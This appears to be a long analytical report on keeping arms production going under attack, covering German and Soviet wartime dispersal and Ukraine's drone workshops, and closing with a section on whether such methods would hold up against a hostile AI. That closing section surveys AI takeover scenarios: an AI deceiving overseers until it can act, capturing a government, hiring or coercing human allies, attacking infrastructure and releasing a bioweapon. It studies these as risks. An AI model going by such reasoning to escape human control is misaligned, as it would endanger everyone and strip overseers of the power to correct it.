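In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry said it had hit AeroDrone, a Kyiv maker of heavy long-range drones, according to *Russia Targets Ukrainian Drone Production Facility in Overnight Attack* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sputnik's *Russian Strike on US Drone Factory in Kiev Makes Clear* (2026) later reported that an attack on 24 July had hit a Kyiv factory belonging to Terminal Autonomy, a drone maker headquartered in the United States. Business Insider confirms that Russia has hit factories in Ukraine, including some that belong to American firms. But it is hard to infer lost production from a hit on a building, and firms have good reason to hide the damage and how long they need to recover.

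Large civilian plants are better documented because they need less secrecy. By October 2026, Russian strikes had closed the German-owned Kromberg & Schubert car wiring factory in the Zhytomyr region and put 3,600 jobs at risk, according to *Russian strikes close plant of Ukraine’s biggest aid backer* (Mukhina, 2026). A drone firm spread across 15 sites would have been much harder to close.

Horowitz and colleagues conclude that Russia has been unable to meaningfully reduce Ukraine's drone production, which they attribute to the industry's workshop structure. The rise in output supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show how many more drones Ukraine would have made without the strikes. They also estimate that Ukraine has $25 billion to $40 billion worth of arms production capacity that it lacks the money to use fully. When Russia destroys a workshop, the government can place the order with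 another firm that has spare capacity. This hides the losses, much as single-shift working did in Germany. If Ukraine had enough money to use all its capacity, each successful strike would reduce output more.

### Parts, power and people

Scattered workshops can still depend on the same suppliers. Horowitz and colleagues say that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and that the share had fallen to about 38 per cent by 2025. The 38 per cent figure probably excludes materials and small electronic parts. Savchii and colleagues report that even motors made in Ukraine contain Chinese magnets, and that Ukrainian frames use carbon fibre that comes mostly from China. They conclude that most production still depends critically on imports.

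Russia cannot bomb these suppliers, but the Chinese government could restrict their exports. OSW thinks a ban aimed only at Ukraine would have limited effect, because most of the goods arrive through other countries. Polish drone exports to Ukraine, for example, rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. A ban on sales to every country would be far worse, though OSW considers it unlikely. Ukrainian component makers told Savchii and colleagues that they could produce much more, but drone makers often prefer Chinese parts because they are cheaper and available in bulk.

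Electricity is another shared supply. After the attacks of 2024, Ukraine could generate only about 15 gigawatts, three to four gigawatts less than peak demand, and some factories had to shut down production lines, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia built Ukraine’s drone storm over three years* (2025). Power cuts may harm the drone makers' suppliers more than the drone makers, because a workshop that mostly solders and tests can probably run on a small generator, while plants that make steel or chemicals cannot.

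Skilled workers are scarce because many have gone abroad or are at the front. The state exempts key staff at firms it classes as critical from the draft, but a company that only supplies parts to drone makers often has no state contract and cannot easily get this status. Russian strikes also make it harder to find space to expand. Meduza reports that property owners do not want tenants who might make their buildings targets.

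Small sites cost more to run, though no one seems to have published a figure comparable to the German estimate of 20 per cent more workers. Karmo Saar of the Estonian drone maker Krattworks told Business Insider that a single large facility would be "a lot more economical, cheaper, and better". The head of Ark Robotics also said he would love to build one huge factory. According to OSW, quality suffers too. Ukraine's drone forces were using more than 250 models in 2025, built to very different standards. The government began requiring certification in December 2024, but this slowed purchases and gave officials new opportunities for corruption.

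### Ukraine's strikes on Russian component plants

Russia still assembles many of its long-range attack drones at one large site, the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan. A Ukrainian drone needs so much fuel to reach Alabuga that it can carry only a small warhead, as the Ukrainian analyst Tatarigami explains in Trench Art's *Ukraine Needs to 'Carpet Bomb' Russia's Shahed Drone Factory*. Tatarigami recommends either carpet bombing the site or aiming several missiles at bottlenecks in production.

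In 2026 Ukraine concentrated its strikes on bottlenecks in Russian arms production. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Hunting Russia’s Missile Factories, Striking Key Links in the Chain*, from a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, lists attacks on a chip plant in Bryansk in March, a maker of jam-resistant antennas in Cheboksary and a semiconductor plant in Voronezh in June, and a rocket propellant works in August. These antennas go into attack drones, ballistic missiles and guided bombs, so a shortage could delay all three.

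On 26 October 2026, Ukraine's General Staff announced a strike on the Energia plant in Yelets, which it called Russia's only maker of batteries for the guidance modules of glide bombs. According to *Ukraine strikes Russian plant producing missile and bomb batteries in Yelets* (Terajima, 2026), the General Staff did not specify the damage, and the Kyiv Independent could not verify its claims. Ukraine had already hit Energia by June 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2025). Ukrainian commanders probably did not think the first strike had closed the plant, since they attacked it again 16 months later. Ukraine also had to strike an electronics plant in Cheboksary a second time after temporary repairs, according to another *Frontline report*.

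The effect on Russian output is unclear. Drone and missile production at Alabuga was still growing in January 2026, according to *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* (Aris, 2026). *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia had added five production halls there by September. The new halls do not prove that Russia has enough parts, and a shortage may take months to show. But Russia can import Chinese components, and it may have stocks of parts, which helped Germany get through the ball-bearing raids of 1943.

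Ukraine has also lacked the weapons to keep a plant closed. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian drones vs Russian defence industrial base* (2025) counted 19 successful strikes on the whole Russian defence industry in one 103-day phase of the campaign. By comparison, the Allies attacked the Leuna oil plant alone 22 times in under a year. Russia evidently still takes the threat seriously. It is building about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops at Alabuga, according to NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026). That is more than a third of the floor space at Mittelwerk.

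### Air defence and allied territory

Ukraine's air defences often shoot down more than 85 per cent of Russia's long-range attack drones, but in 2026 they have stopped only 10.2 per cent of its ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*. Cheap interceptors help against drones. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* reports that one Ukrainian model, the Sting, costs about $2,500. Ukraine still depends on Western air defence systems for protection against missiles.

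The missiles are dangerous, but there are far fewer of them than drones, and Russia also wants them for power stations, cities and military targets, so it has little reason to use one on a workshop with 30 employees. This protection is weakening because Russia increased the number of ballistic missiles it fired by more than 700 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

Drones are cheap enough to use on small targets. *Russia Produces 30,000 Attack Drones Annually, Plans to Double Output* (Petriv) reports that Russia was making about 30,000 long-range attack drones a year in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. If Ukraine shot down 85 per cent of 30,000, some 4,500 would still get through. Ukraine has more than 900 makers of unmanned systems. If half of them had five sites each, there would be about 2,250 sites. Russia would have enough drones to hit every one if it knew the addresses and had no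 other targets. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that some of the drones now carry cameras and can strike precisely in Kyiv. The sites' safety therefore depends heavily on Russia not knowing where they are.

Factories in allied countries are safer still. Danylyuk and Watling write that Ukraine's partners "have become its strategic depth". They provide a safe rear area, as the Urals did for the Soviet Union, but this one depends on Russia's reluctance to start a wider war rather than on distance. Denmark pays for Ukrainian firms to make weapons on Danish soil, and Frontline Robotics has a joint venture in Germany. Ark Robotics produces in Estonia, and another company, ReconCraft, plans to build sea drones in Oregon.

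Russian strikes are only one reason for these moves. Oleg Rogynskyy, who heads the drone company Uforce, told the Wall Street Journal that Ukrainian firms also want funding and bigger markets. The people who run arms factories abroad are not entirely safe either. Business Insider notes that a NATO official has confirmed a Russian plot to kill the head of Rheinmetall, a German company that makes weapons for Ukraine. But Russia has not bombed the factories abroad, so they can be larger and more efficient than those in Ukraine.

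## Hiding factories and what constant surveillance would change

Ukraine's drone workshops are much safer because Russia doesn't have a list of their addresses. German aircraft plants gained similar protection when they dispersed in 1944. British and American analysts lost track of many of them and badly underestimated their output. An attacker today can watch a country far more closely, but may still lack the weapons to strike the factories it finds.

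### How the Allies found German plants

The Allies began with detailed information on most of Germany's pre-war aircraft industry. From June 1943 a group of British and American officers called the Jockey Committee met every Tuesday to review new intelligence and list the aircraft targets most worth attacking.

Air photographs were the Allies' best source of intelligence. In the search for V-1 and V-2 sites, their aircraft photographed 7,500 square miles of France four times, flew over Peenemünde 50 times and took 1.25 million pictures, according to *Building an Air Intelligence Organization*, from *Piercing the Fog*, a history of American air intelligence.

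The economist W. W. Rostow worked in London for the Economic Objectives Unit, a group of American civilians who studied targets for the air force. In *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, he recalls that the unit compared photographs with agents' reports and prisoner interrogations, and cleaned a pile of German ball bearings to record the markings. Its analysts also visited British factories that did the same work as the German ones, to learn which buildings mattered most. They wrote 285 reports on individual plants in 18 months. The bombers could not use much of this detail, because a formation's bombs usually covered a larger area than the plant, so crews might as well aim at the middle.

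Intercepted messages helped the Allies less than their reputation suggests. Ultra, the intelligence from decoded German radio traffic, gave accurate figures for the strength of air force units, but military radio rarely carried news from factories. American codebreakers did read a message in which the Japanese naval attaché in Germany mentioned that plants were moving. The Allies learned more about production from people. In September 1943 a former Italian representative at the German aircraft ministry told them that Germany meant to raise monthly fighter output from 500 in January 1943 to 2,000 by late 1944.

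### Why the estimates failed

German officials told the US Strategic Bombing Survey that they had been amazed by how much the Allies knew, but Allied information got worse as the plants dispersed. Analysts had estimated production from aircraft serial numbers, the size of plants and agents' reports, and all three methods became harder to use when one plant was split into ten. Low-level photographic flights might have found the new sites, but German fighters and anti-aircraft guns usually made them too dangerous. The Allies never located the forest factories. They also never bombed a large aeronautical research institute near Brunswick, whose wind tunnels and laboratories stood in the woods around an airfield.

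The Survey later compared Allied estimates with German records. The table gives monthly averages.

| Period | Single-engine fighters, estimated | Single-engine fighters, actual | All aircraft, estimated | All aircraft, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, first half | 325 | 244 | 1,575 | 880 |
| 1941, second half | 360 | 232 | 1,725 | 870 |
| 1942, first half | 410 | 323 | 1,820 | 1,115 |
| 1942, second half | 435 | 434 | 1,880 | 1,341 |
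| 1943, first half | 595 | 753 | 2,030 | 1,985 |
| 1943, second half | 645 | 851 | 2,115 | 2,172 |
| 1944, first half | 655 | 1,581 | 1,870 | 2,811 |

Dispersal cannot explain all of these errors. The estimates for 1941 were almost twice the true figure, probably because analysts assumed Germany was fully using its large plants. The estimated totals for 1943 were very close, but only because an overestimate of other aircraft cancelled out an underestimate of fighters.

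The official estimate for 1944 was 22,440 aircraft, while German records show 39,807 deliveries. The estimate is exactly 12 times the monthly figure for the first half of the year, so the analysts seem to have extended that rate to December. Even for the months they had studied, their estimate was a third too low.

Analysts also overestimated the damage from the raids. They could see a wrecked roof in a photograph but not the machines under it. After the war, the Survey's teams visited the airframe plants and rated more than 60 per cent of the wartime estimates of equipment damage as poor. After the October 1943 raid on Schweinfurt, the first reading of the photographs suggested that the bombers had destroyed 75 per cent of the target. The American commander, General Eaker, expected the ball-bearing works to be out of business "for a long, long time". The raid had severely damaged only about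 a tenth of the critical machine tools.

The Economic Objectives Unit thought Big Week had cut output of single-engine fighters from 950 a month to 250. Output was probably still just under 1,000. A British despatch in The London Gazette (1947) gives wartime estimates of 650 fighters for January and 600 for February, so Allied analysts did not agree on how many fighters Germany was making before the raids. The German figure for January was 1,315.

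Some of the people involved knew how weak their evidence was. A British wartime paper, *Effect of the Allied Bombing Offensive in Weakening German Resistance to "Overlord"*, calls the information on aircraft production in April and May "unsatisfactory" and the estimates "entirely tentative". In July the head of American air intelligence in Europe wrote that there was more production than the British had yet found. By then the optimistic reports had helped persuade American commanders to turn from aircraft plants to oil. The decision was right, even though it was based partly on mistaken reports, because the fighters the analysts had missed soon ran short of fuel.

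### What can reveal a factory now

In 1944 a pilot had to fly over a plant in clear weather and bring the film home. Satellites now photograph much of the world's land every day, and fighters can't reach them. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, but radar satellites send out their own radio waves, which pass through cloud, so they also work at night and in overcast weather. Infrared sensors can pick up the heat of a furnace. Frequent pictures are useful mainly because they show change, such as new foundations or lorries at a building that used to be empty.

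A factory also leaves traces unrelated to its appearance. It uses electricity and generates traffic. Its workers carry phones, and its managers order materials and advertise jobs online. Most of these traces are weak evidence alone, since a workshop that solders circuit boards may use no more power than an office, but together they can rule out many buildings. The defender has some control over these traces, because power and phone records usually belong to companies on its territory, and an enemy would have to steal or buy the records.

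Constant surveillance probably makes the most difference to medium-sized sites. Steelworks and refineries were easy to find even in 1943, and a workshop of ten people is still hard to tell from any other small business. Messerschmitt's forest factory at Horgau, with more than 800 workers, was between these extremes. The trees hid it from occasional aircraft, but they would not have hidden its daily deliveries, heat and power use from an enemy who measured them for months.

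### Alabuga

Russia's drone plant at Alabuga is plainly visible in satellite images. In May 2026 analysts of such images found that the site had grown by 340 hectares in a year. In September the German newspaper Bild put the expansion area at more than 1,000 hectares and the plant's capacity at up to 11,000 drones a month, according to NV. That would be up to 132,000 a year, more than four times the number of long-range attack drones Russia was reportedly making in 2025. The comparison is loose because Bild's figure includes the Gerbera, a cheap drone that Russia often uses as a decoy. Satellite images of the plant's roofs also cannot show how many drones it produces.

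The images also show the plant's defences going up. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Satellite images reveal two-layer defense system around Alabuga Shahed drone plant* (2026) reports that Spencer Faragasso, of the Institute for Science and International Security, found builders putting up two rings of towers, which analysts think will carry metal mesh to stop drones and cruise missiles. The Ukrainian analyst who found the underground workshops at Alabuga thinks Russia got the idea from the first Ukrainian strikes there. He expects the site to become steadily harder and more expensive to hit.

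So Ukraine knows where the plant is, roughly how big it is and what Russia is adding to it, yet the plant keeps growing. Ukraine's difficulty is getting enough explosive that far, and better satellite images would do little to help. The images may even become less informative, since they can show builders digging an underground hall but not what happens inside once it is covered.

### A model of finding and restoring

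How much damage surveillance does depends on how quickly the owners can get a site working again. Suppose that an attacker finds and disables each working site at an average rate of *a* per month, and that the owner needs *T* months to restore it. On average the site works for 1/*a* months, stands idle for *T* months and then starts again. The long-run share of sites working is the working time divided by the length of the whole cycle:

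(1/*a*) ÷ (1/*a* + *T*) = 1/(1 + *aT*)

| Restoration time | *a* = 0.1 (once in 10 months) | *a* = 0.5 (once in 2 months) | *a* = 2 (twice a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 months | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 25% | 8% |

The left-hand column is close to what German aircraft plants faced. The Survey's list of repeat attacks includes 369 attacks on 130 aircraft targets over about 25 months, or 0.11 attacks per target per month. Its mission records show only 253 attacks on airframe and engine plants, which would make the rate 0.08. Many raids did not stop production, so the true value of *a* was lower still. At that rate, most plants would be working at any given time, even if each closure lasted two months.

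The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, that the attacker has enough weapons, that nobody attacks a site under repair, and that the owner can always restore a site. If an attack kills the only people who know how to run a plant, *T* may be very long.

That last assumption is wrong for the Leuna oil plant, which bombers often hit again before repair crews had finished. If attacks arrive at random and each one sets repairs back to the beginning, a site works only if it has escaped attack for the past *T* months, which has a probability of e^(−*aT*). With *a* = 2 and *T* = 2, this is about 2 per cent instead of 20, while with *a* = 0.1 the result hardly changes. Leuna averaged 9 per cent of capacity, which would match a restoration time of about six weeks in this version of the model. After the second raid, Leuna took about five weeks to get back to 75 per cent, so the fit is fairly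 good, although a real plant recovers gradually rather than all at once.

Better surveillance shortens the time an attacker needs to find a site, but not the time needed to disable it. Suppose finding a site takes nine months and disabling it takes one, so that *a* is 0.1. With *T* = 2, instant detection would reduce the share working from 83 to 33 per cent. But if finding takes one month and disabling takes nine, which may be closer to the truth at Alabuga, instant detection would reduce the share only from 83 to 82 per cent.

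The supply of weapons also limits how many workshops an attacker can close. If 4,500 Russian attack drones a year got past Ukraine's air defences, 375 would get through each month. If Russia knew the addresses of 2,250 Ukrainian workshops and had no other targets, and each of those drones closed one workshop for two months, about 750 would be closed at any time and two-thirds would still be working. If the owners could reopen in two weeks, which seems possible for such simple workshops, more than 90 per cent would be working. Russia plans to double its drone output. If twice as many drones got through and each closure lasted two months, only a third of the workshops would be working.

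### False alarms, decoys and old data

An attacker would not know every address. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings, including 2,250 arms workshops, and a detection system flags 90 per cent of the workshops but also 1 per cent of the other buildings. Its list would contain about 2,000 workshops and 10,000 bakeries, garages and offices. An attacker who struck everything on the list would waste five out of six weapons and kill many people who had nothing to do with the war. Checking each building first would take time. Better accuracy could make a large difference, because if the system wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the other buildings, about two-thirds of the list would be workshops.

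Decoys exploit the same weakness. If Ukraine had a convincing fake for every real workshop, half of Russia's 375 drones a month would hit fakes, and the share of workshops still working would rise from two-thirds to 83 per cent. But a painted shed is no longer very convincing, and a decoy now needs some traffic, heat and power use for months, which takes money and people. It may be cheaper to make a real workshop look like an ordinary business.

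Information on factory locations also goes out of date. In the summer of 1945 American bombers wrecked several Japanese factories that firms had already emptied. Dispersed producers move often and use ordinary buildings, so an address that was right in March may belong to someone else by June.

Software can work through target lists much faster than people can, which makes old data more dangerous. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-assisted targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast such a system can find new ones.

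One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

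These explanations may all be partly true. If the records on a building are wrong, a faster system passes the mistake on sooner and leaves people less time to notice it. Iran's underground missile plants also reopened soon, despite the speed of the attack.

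## Whether relocation and dispersal would work against a hostile AI

A hostile AI here means a system that works against people's interests and that its developers can no longer control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book that developers who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They expect everyone on Earth to die as a result. A review on the legal and security website Lawfare calls this unproven, partly because the book does not settle whether such an AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

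The wartime record offers one reason to think it might fail. The argument has three premises:

1. Countries have kept their factories producing under severe attack by moving, scattering, duplicating and hiding them.
2. The conditions that made this possible would also hold against a hostile AI.
3. A hostile AI could not win without stopping human industry.

If all three are true, human industry could at least delay defeat, and it might outlast the AI. The main writers on AI takeover do not seem to have considered wartime evacuation or dispersal. Applying the historical cases to a hostile AI is therefore an inference, and less certain than the findings about the cases themselves.

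The closest published argument on this question comes from Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He led a 2025 RAND study that began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out. The team ended up less sure, and judged that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

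Humanity could also survive far greater losses than its industry could. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. That is less than a third of the number who worked in the Soviet arms industry at its wartime peak, and the survivors would be scattered across the world.

### What continued production achieves

Past defenders kept producing, often for years. Japan did worst, and its factories were already short of metal before the heavy bombing began. But high output did not always decide the war. Germany doubled its fighter production during 1944 but lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use the aircraft. The Soviet recovery mattered so much because an army was still fighting and could use the tanks at once.

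Time gained by keeping factories running would likewise only postpone defeat unless people had a way to beat the AI. They might cut off the power to its computers, rebuild networks with software they trusted, or take back the machines it controlled. All of this would need engineers, spare parts and electricity, so a working industry would help a great deal.

### Whether an AI needs human factories

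Both sides of the debate agree that an AI needs a physical base. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure, and that material resources help with most goals. They see this as a reason for an AI to want control of the physical world, while sceptics see its dependence on infrastructure as a weakness.

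An essay from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. People run the power stations that supply its computers. Its processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

One reply is that an AI could run for years on existing chips and solar panels while it learned to make more. The essay argues that this would mean gambling its future on skills it had never tested. If it tested them first, people would notice the tests much more easily than deception about its goals.

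However, they might notice and not be alarmed, because companies already want AI to do this work, and an AI that learned to run a chip plant might look like a good product. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, expects strong commercial pressure to automate chip production.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems, together with robots, mines and factories, could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

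Lee's main reason is that physical work always takes longer to automate than people expect. A robot that needs a factory repair every week is of little use, however clever its software. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

The Soviet evacuation gives this some support, since the Kharkov engine works restarted quickly with its own managers and skilled staff. But other plants trained many inexperienced workers within months, and Cotra expects future AI systems to learn by trial and error much faster than today's. The wartime cases can't show how fast a machine would learn.

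They also disagree about how many people an AI would need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra suggests a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and cables are spread over the world and each needs someone on site for the jobs robots can't do.

If Lee is right, an AI would have to be careful about what it destroyed. Tens of millions of workers need food, housing, transport and power, and so do the people who supply them. The Soviet economy came close to collapse in 1942 because arms production had taken so much from everything else.

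An AI's dependence on human factories protects them, but it also undermines the claim that the AI would have to stop them. An AI that needed the factories would try to control them and keep them running. Dispersal does little against this, because it is a defence against an enemy who wants to stop production.

### Winning without attacking factories

AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario, describes a takeover of this kind. By the end of 2027 an American company's best system, Agent-5, could plausibly launch an open coup. It holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead it becomes a trusted adviser to officials and gains power through ordinary lobbying and office politics.

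The AI never needs to bomb a factory in this scenario. The government then builds robots in large numbers, which it wanted to do anyway. Once there are enough of them, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues to industrialise, according to AI 2027's summary.

The scenario is not evidence that events would go this way, and it comes with the caveat that writing it is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But one plausible counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an AI *must* stop human industry, and this one is fairly plausible because it doesn't require the AI to persuade anyone of anything outlandish.

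People might also surrender while most of their industry is still intact, as the Existential Risk Observatory argues in its reply to Vermeer, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Germany could then use Dutch factories and machinery, including the Philips equipment that prisoners later operated at Porta Westfalica.

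The ratio is a little misleading, because the German army had already invaded the Netherlands. Bombing persuaded the Dutch to surrender because they had little hope of holding the ground. Far deadlier air raids did not make Germany surrender. An AI with no army would find it much harder to force a surrender this way, unless people believed that it could carry out worse threats.

An AI could also harm the workers and leave the machines intact, and it would have good reason to prefer this if it expected to run the factories later. Some evacuated Soviet plants had machines but stood idle for lack of workers. Spreading a plant over 30 sites would not help if too few people were well enough to work at any of them.

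In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026) speculates that in a future war, breaking up a society's shared sense of reality could do more damage than bombs. He does not estimate how much disruption a society could withstand, but the idea fits Harrison's model of how the Soviet war effort might have collapsed. If people came to believe that the war was lost, or that their own government was the enemy, many might stop working even in undamaged factories.

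### Three kinds of attacker

Whether relocation and dispersal would work depends heavily on what the AI controls. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each condition that helped past defenders would hold up against three kinds of attacker.

| Condition | AI with computer access but few machines | AI with human allies or a captured state | AI with large robot forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe rear area | Distance gives little protection from network attacks, but the AI cannot occupy ground | Only in countries it has not captured | Perhaps nowhere for long |
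| Poor information and slow strikes | Good information, few physical strikes | Good information, with police or troops to act on it | Good information and fast strikes |
| Working transport and power | At risk wherever software controls them | Probably working, but for the AI | At risk from repeated attack |
| Trusted communications | Doubtful | Very doubtful | Doubtful |
| A state that can direct labour | Yes, once officials understand the threat | Not in the captured state | Only where people still hold territory |
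| Outside supply | Slower, but possible | From countries it has not captured | From places its forces have not reached |
| Time | Probably favours people at first | Probably favours the AI | Favours whichever side's industry grows faster |

The divisions are not fixed. An AI that began with only computer access could hire people, and one that controlled a government could order robots. People would have their best chance at the start, but they might not yet know they were under attack.

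### An AI with few machines

Software attacks may be easier to sustain than bombing. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) note that a robot weapon soon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a single one that goes out of control is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. A software agent needs none of these supplies and can copy itself. German air raids on Britain died down when Germany sent its aircraft east, but software attacks might continue for as long as the AI had computers to run on.

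Current AI systems are already good at breaking into computers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. But being good at hacking is still far from being able to shut down a country's industry and keep it shut down.

Moving a factory would be a poor defence against this attacker. Factories that run on the same networked software could all stop at once, however far apart they are. Staff who could run the machines by hand, or restore them from clean copies of the software, would be much more useful. This resembles German repair work more than the Soviet evacuation, because the aim is to restore production quickly rather than move it out of reach. Dubber and Lazar likewise recommend non-digital backups for essential services.

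The speed of repair would matter a great deal, as it does in the find-and-restore model. Repair should be faster after a software attack, which usually leaves the building standing and safe to enter. But if the repair crew did not find out how the AI got in, the same attack could succeed again the next day.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what officials thought they would need in such a crisis. RAND ran four exercises in 2025 in which current and former officials, along with policy analysts, played the US president's senior security advisers. The exercises began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

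Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down compromised machines but thought the government had little ability to do this selectively. They also wanted backup systems for essential services such as food, finance and health care. Some thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

The researchers wrote this attack into the scenario, so the exercises are not evidence that an AI could carry it out. They are some evidence that experienced officials do not think they have a plan for it.

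A government that switched off every suspect system might also stop more factories than the AI had. Dispersal had a similar effect in Japan, where aircraft firms lost more output by dismantling and moving their production lines than they lost to direct attack, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's specialists. The government would need to know in advance which systems its power, transport and food supplies could do without.

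Participants in one exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. This would be a new problem for a country reorganising its industry. Soviet officials in 1941 ignored or delayed many orders, but they could usually assume that an order from Moscow was genuine. If managers could not trust messages, officials might have to carry instructions in person, as Milch and Saur did when they toured German aircraft plants by train. This would be slow. It could work for a few hundred important factories, but a modern supply chain has many thousands of firms.

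In this case the AI still depends on people for electricity and repairs, which gives the defenders another powerful way to fight it. An AI with few machines could not physically stop an engineer from disconnecting a data centre, so Zweibelson seems too dismissive in regarding the idea of cutting off an AI's power as wishful thinking. The difficulty would be finding all the computers it was using and persuading their owners and foreign governments to switch them off.

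### An AI with human allies

An AI does not need robots if people will act for it. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND suggests that an AI could steal money and hire them. Many might not know who they were working for, while others might know and agree with its aims or expect it to win.

Lee accepts that an AI might one day run a society by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces, but doubts that they would put up with it. However, many people will work for a power they hate if they see no alternative. Nazi Germany kept its arms factories running with large numbers of coerced foreigners and prisoners.

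The same record suggests that coerced workers would cause an AI a lot of trouble. Prisoners sabotaged rockets at Mittelwerk, and many Soviet conscripts deserted from war plants. An AI could watch workers more closely than the SS or the Soviet police did, which might reduce sabotage and desertion. But the more it relied on coerced people, the more they could do to stop it, at least until robots replaced them.

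It would be much worse if the AI captured a government. The power to draft workers, allocate steel and requisition buildings helped the Soviet Union survive. An AI that controlled a government could use the same power to build what it wanted and call it national defence. It could also order factories to evacuate, or ask for a full list of dispersed sites, saying it needed the list to protect them.

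Even so, people inside a captured state might resist. In AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks evidence that an earlier system, Agent-4, is working against its developers, and the public is furious. A joint committee of company and government representatives still votes six to four to keep using the system, partly from fear that China will catch up. In the scenario, people lose control through this decision, while every factory is still working. The vote would have gone the other way if two members had switched sides.

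Countries that the AI had not captured could provide a rear area and supplies, as Ukraine's partners do now, but they would have to recognise the danger and trust one another. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. Before they knew who was responsible, however, they considered some options on the assumption that China had attacked. They could not prepare to fight China over Taiwan and ask for its help at the same time.

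In this case the wartime methods would mainly help the countries that were still free, which could duplicate essential plants at home and stop relying on suppliers in the captured state. Inside that state, scattered workshops might help a resistance movement, but they could not easily replace the steelworks and power stations that the government controlled.

### An AI with robot forces

An AI that could take and hold ground would be the most familiar threat, something like an invading army with very good surveillance. Humans could move their factories away from it, as the Soviets did, but only to places its forces could not soon reach.

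No AI has such forces today. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Germany's airframe industry alone employed more than 25 times that many people in 1944. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

Other kinds of robot are far more common. The world made about 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025. Robotic arms in factories usually stay in one place, and drones need someone to charge and maintain them. People own nearly all of these machines, although an AI might gain control of some through their software.

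Denain and Rivière also think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take at least six to nine months to build, even in China. The supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, now limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

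These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion. A more capable AI might speed it up, but an expansion on this scale would need many human workers at first and would be impossible to hide, so people would have to permit it. Large robot forces are therefore most likely to appear after an AI has gained the trust of a government or company, or after governments have built robot armies for their own reasons and then lost control of them.

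Experts also disagree about what the robots could do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that present designs will not learn skilled handling, despite heavy investment. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* is more optimistic, reporting that language models can already choose a robot's next action, though fast, fine control of movement and force remains the hardest part. Binder adds that many tools could be mounted directly on a robotic arm, so a robot would not always need dexterous hands.

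If these problems are solved, growth could be very fast. Binder calculates from American data on what each industry buys from the others that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, after several slower years building enough robots. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a podcast interview with Binder from the research group Forethought, thinks this shows that such growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

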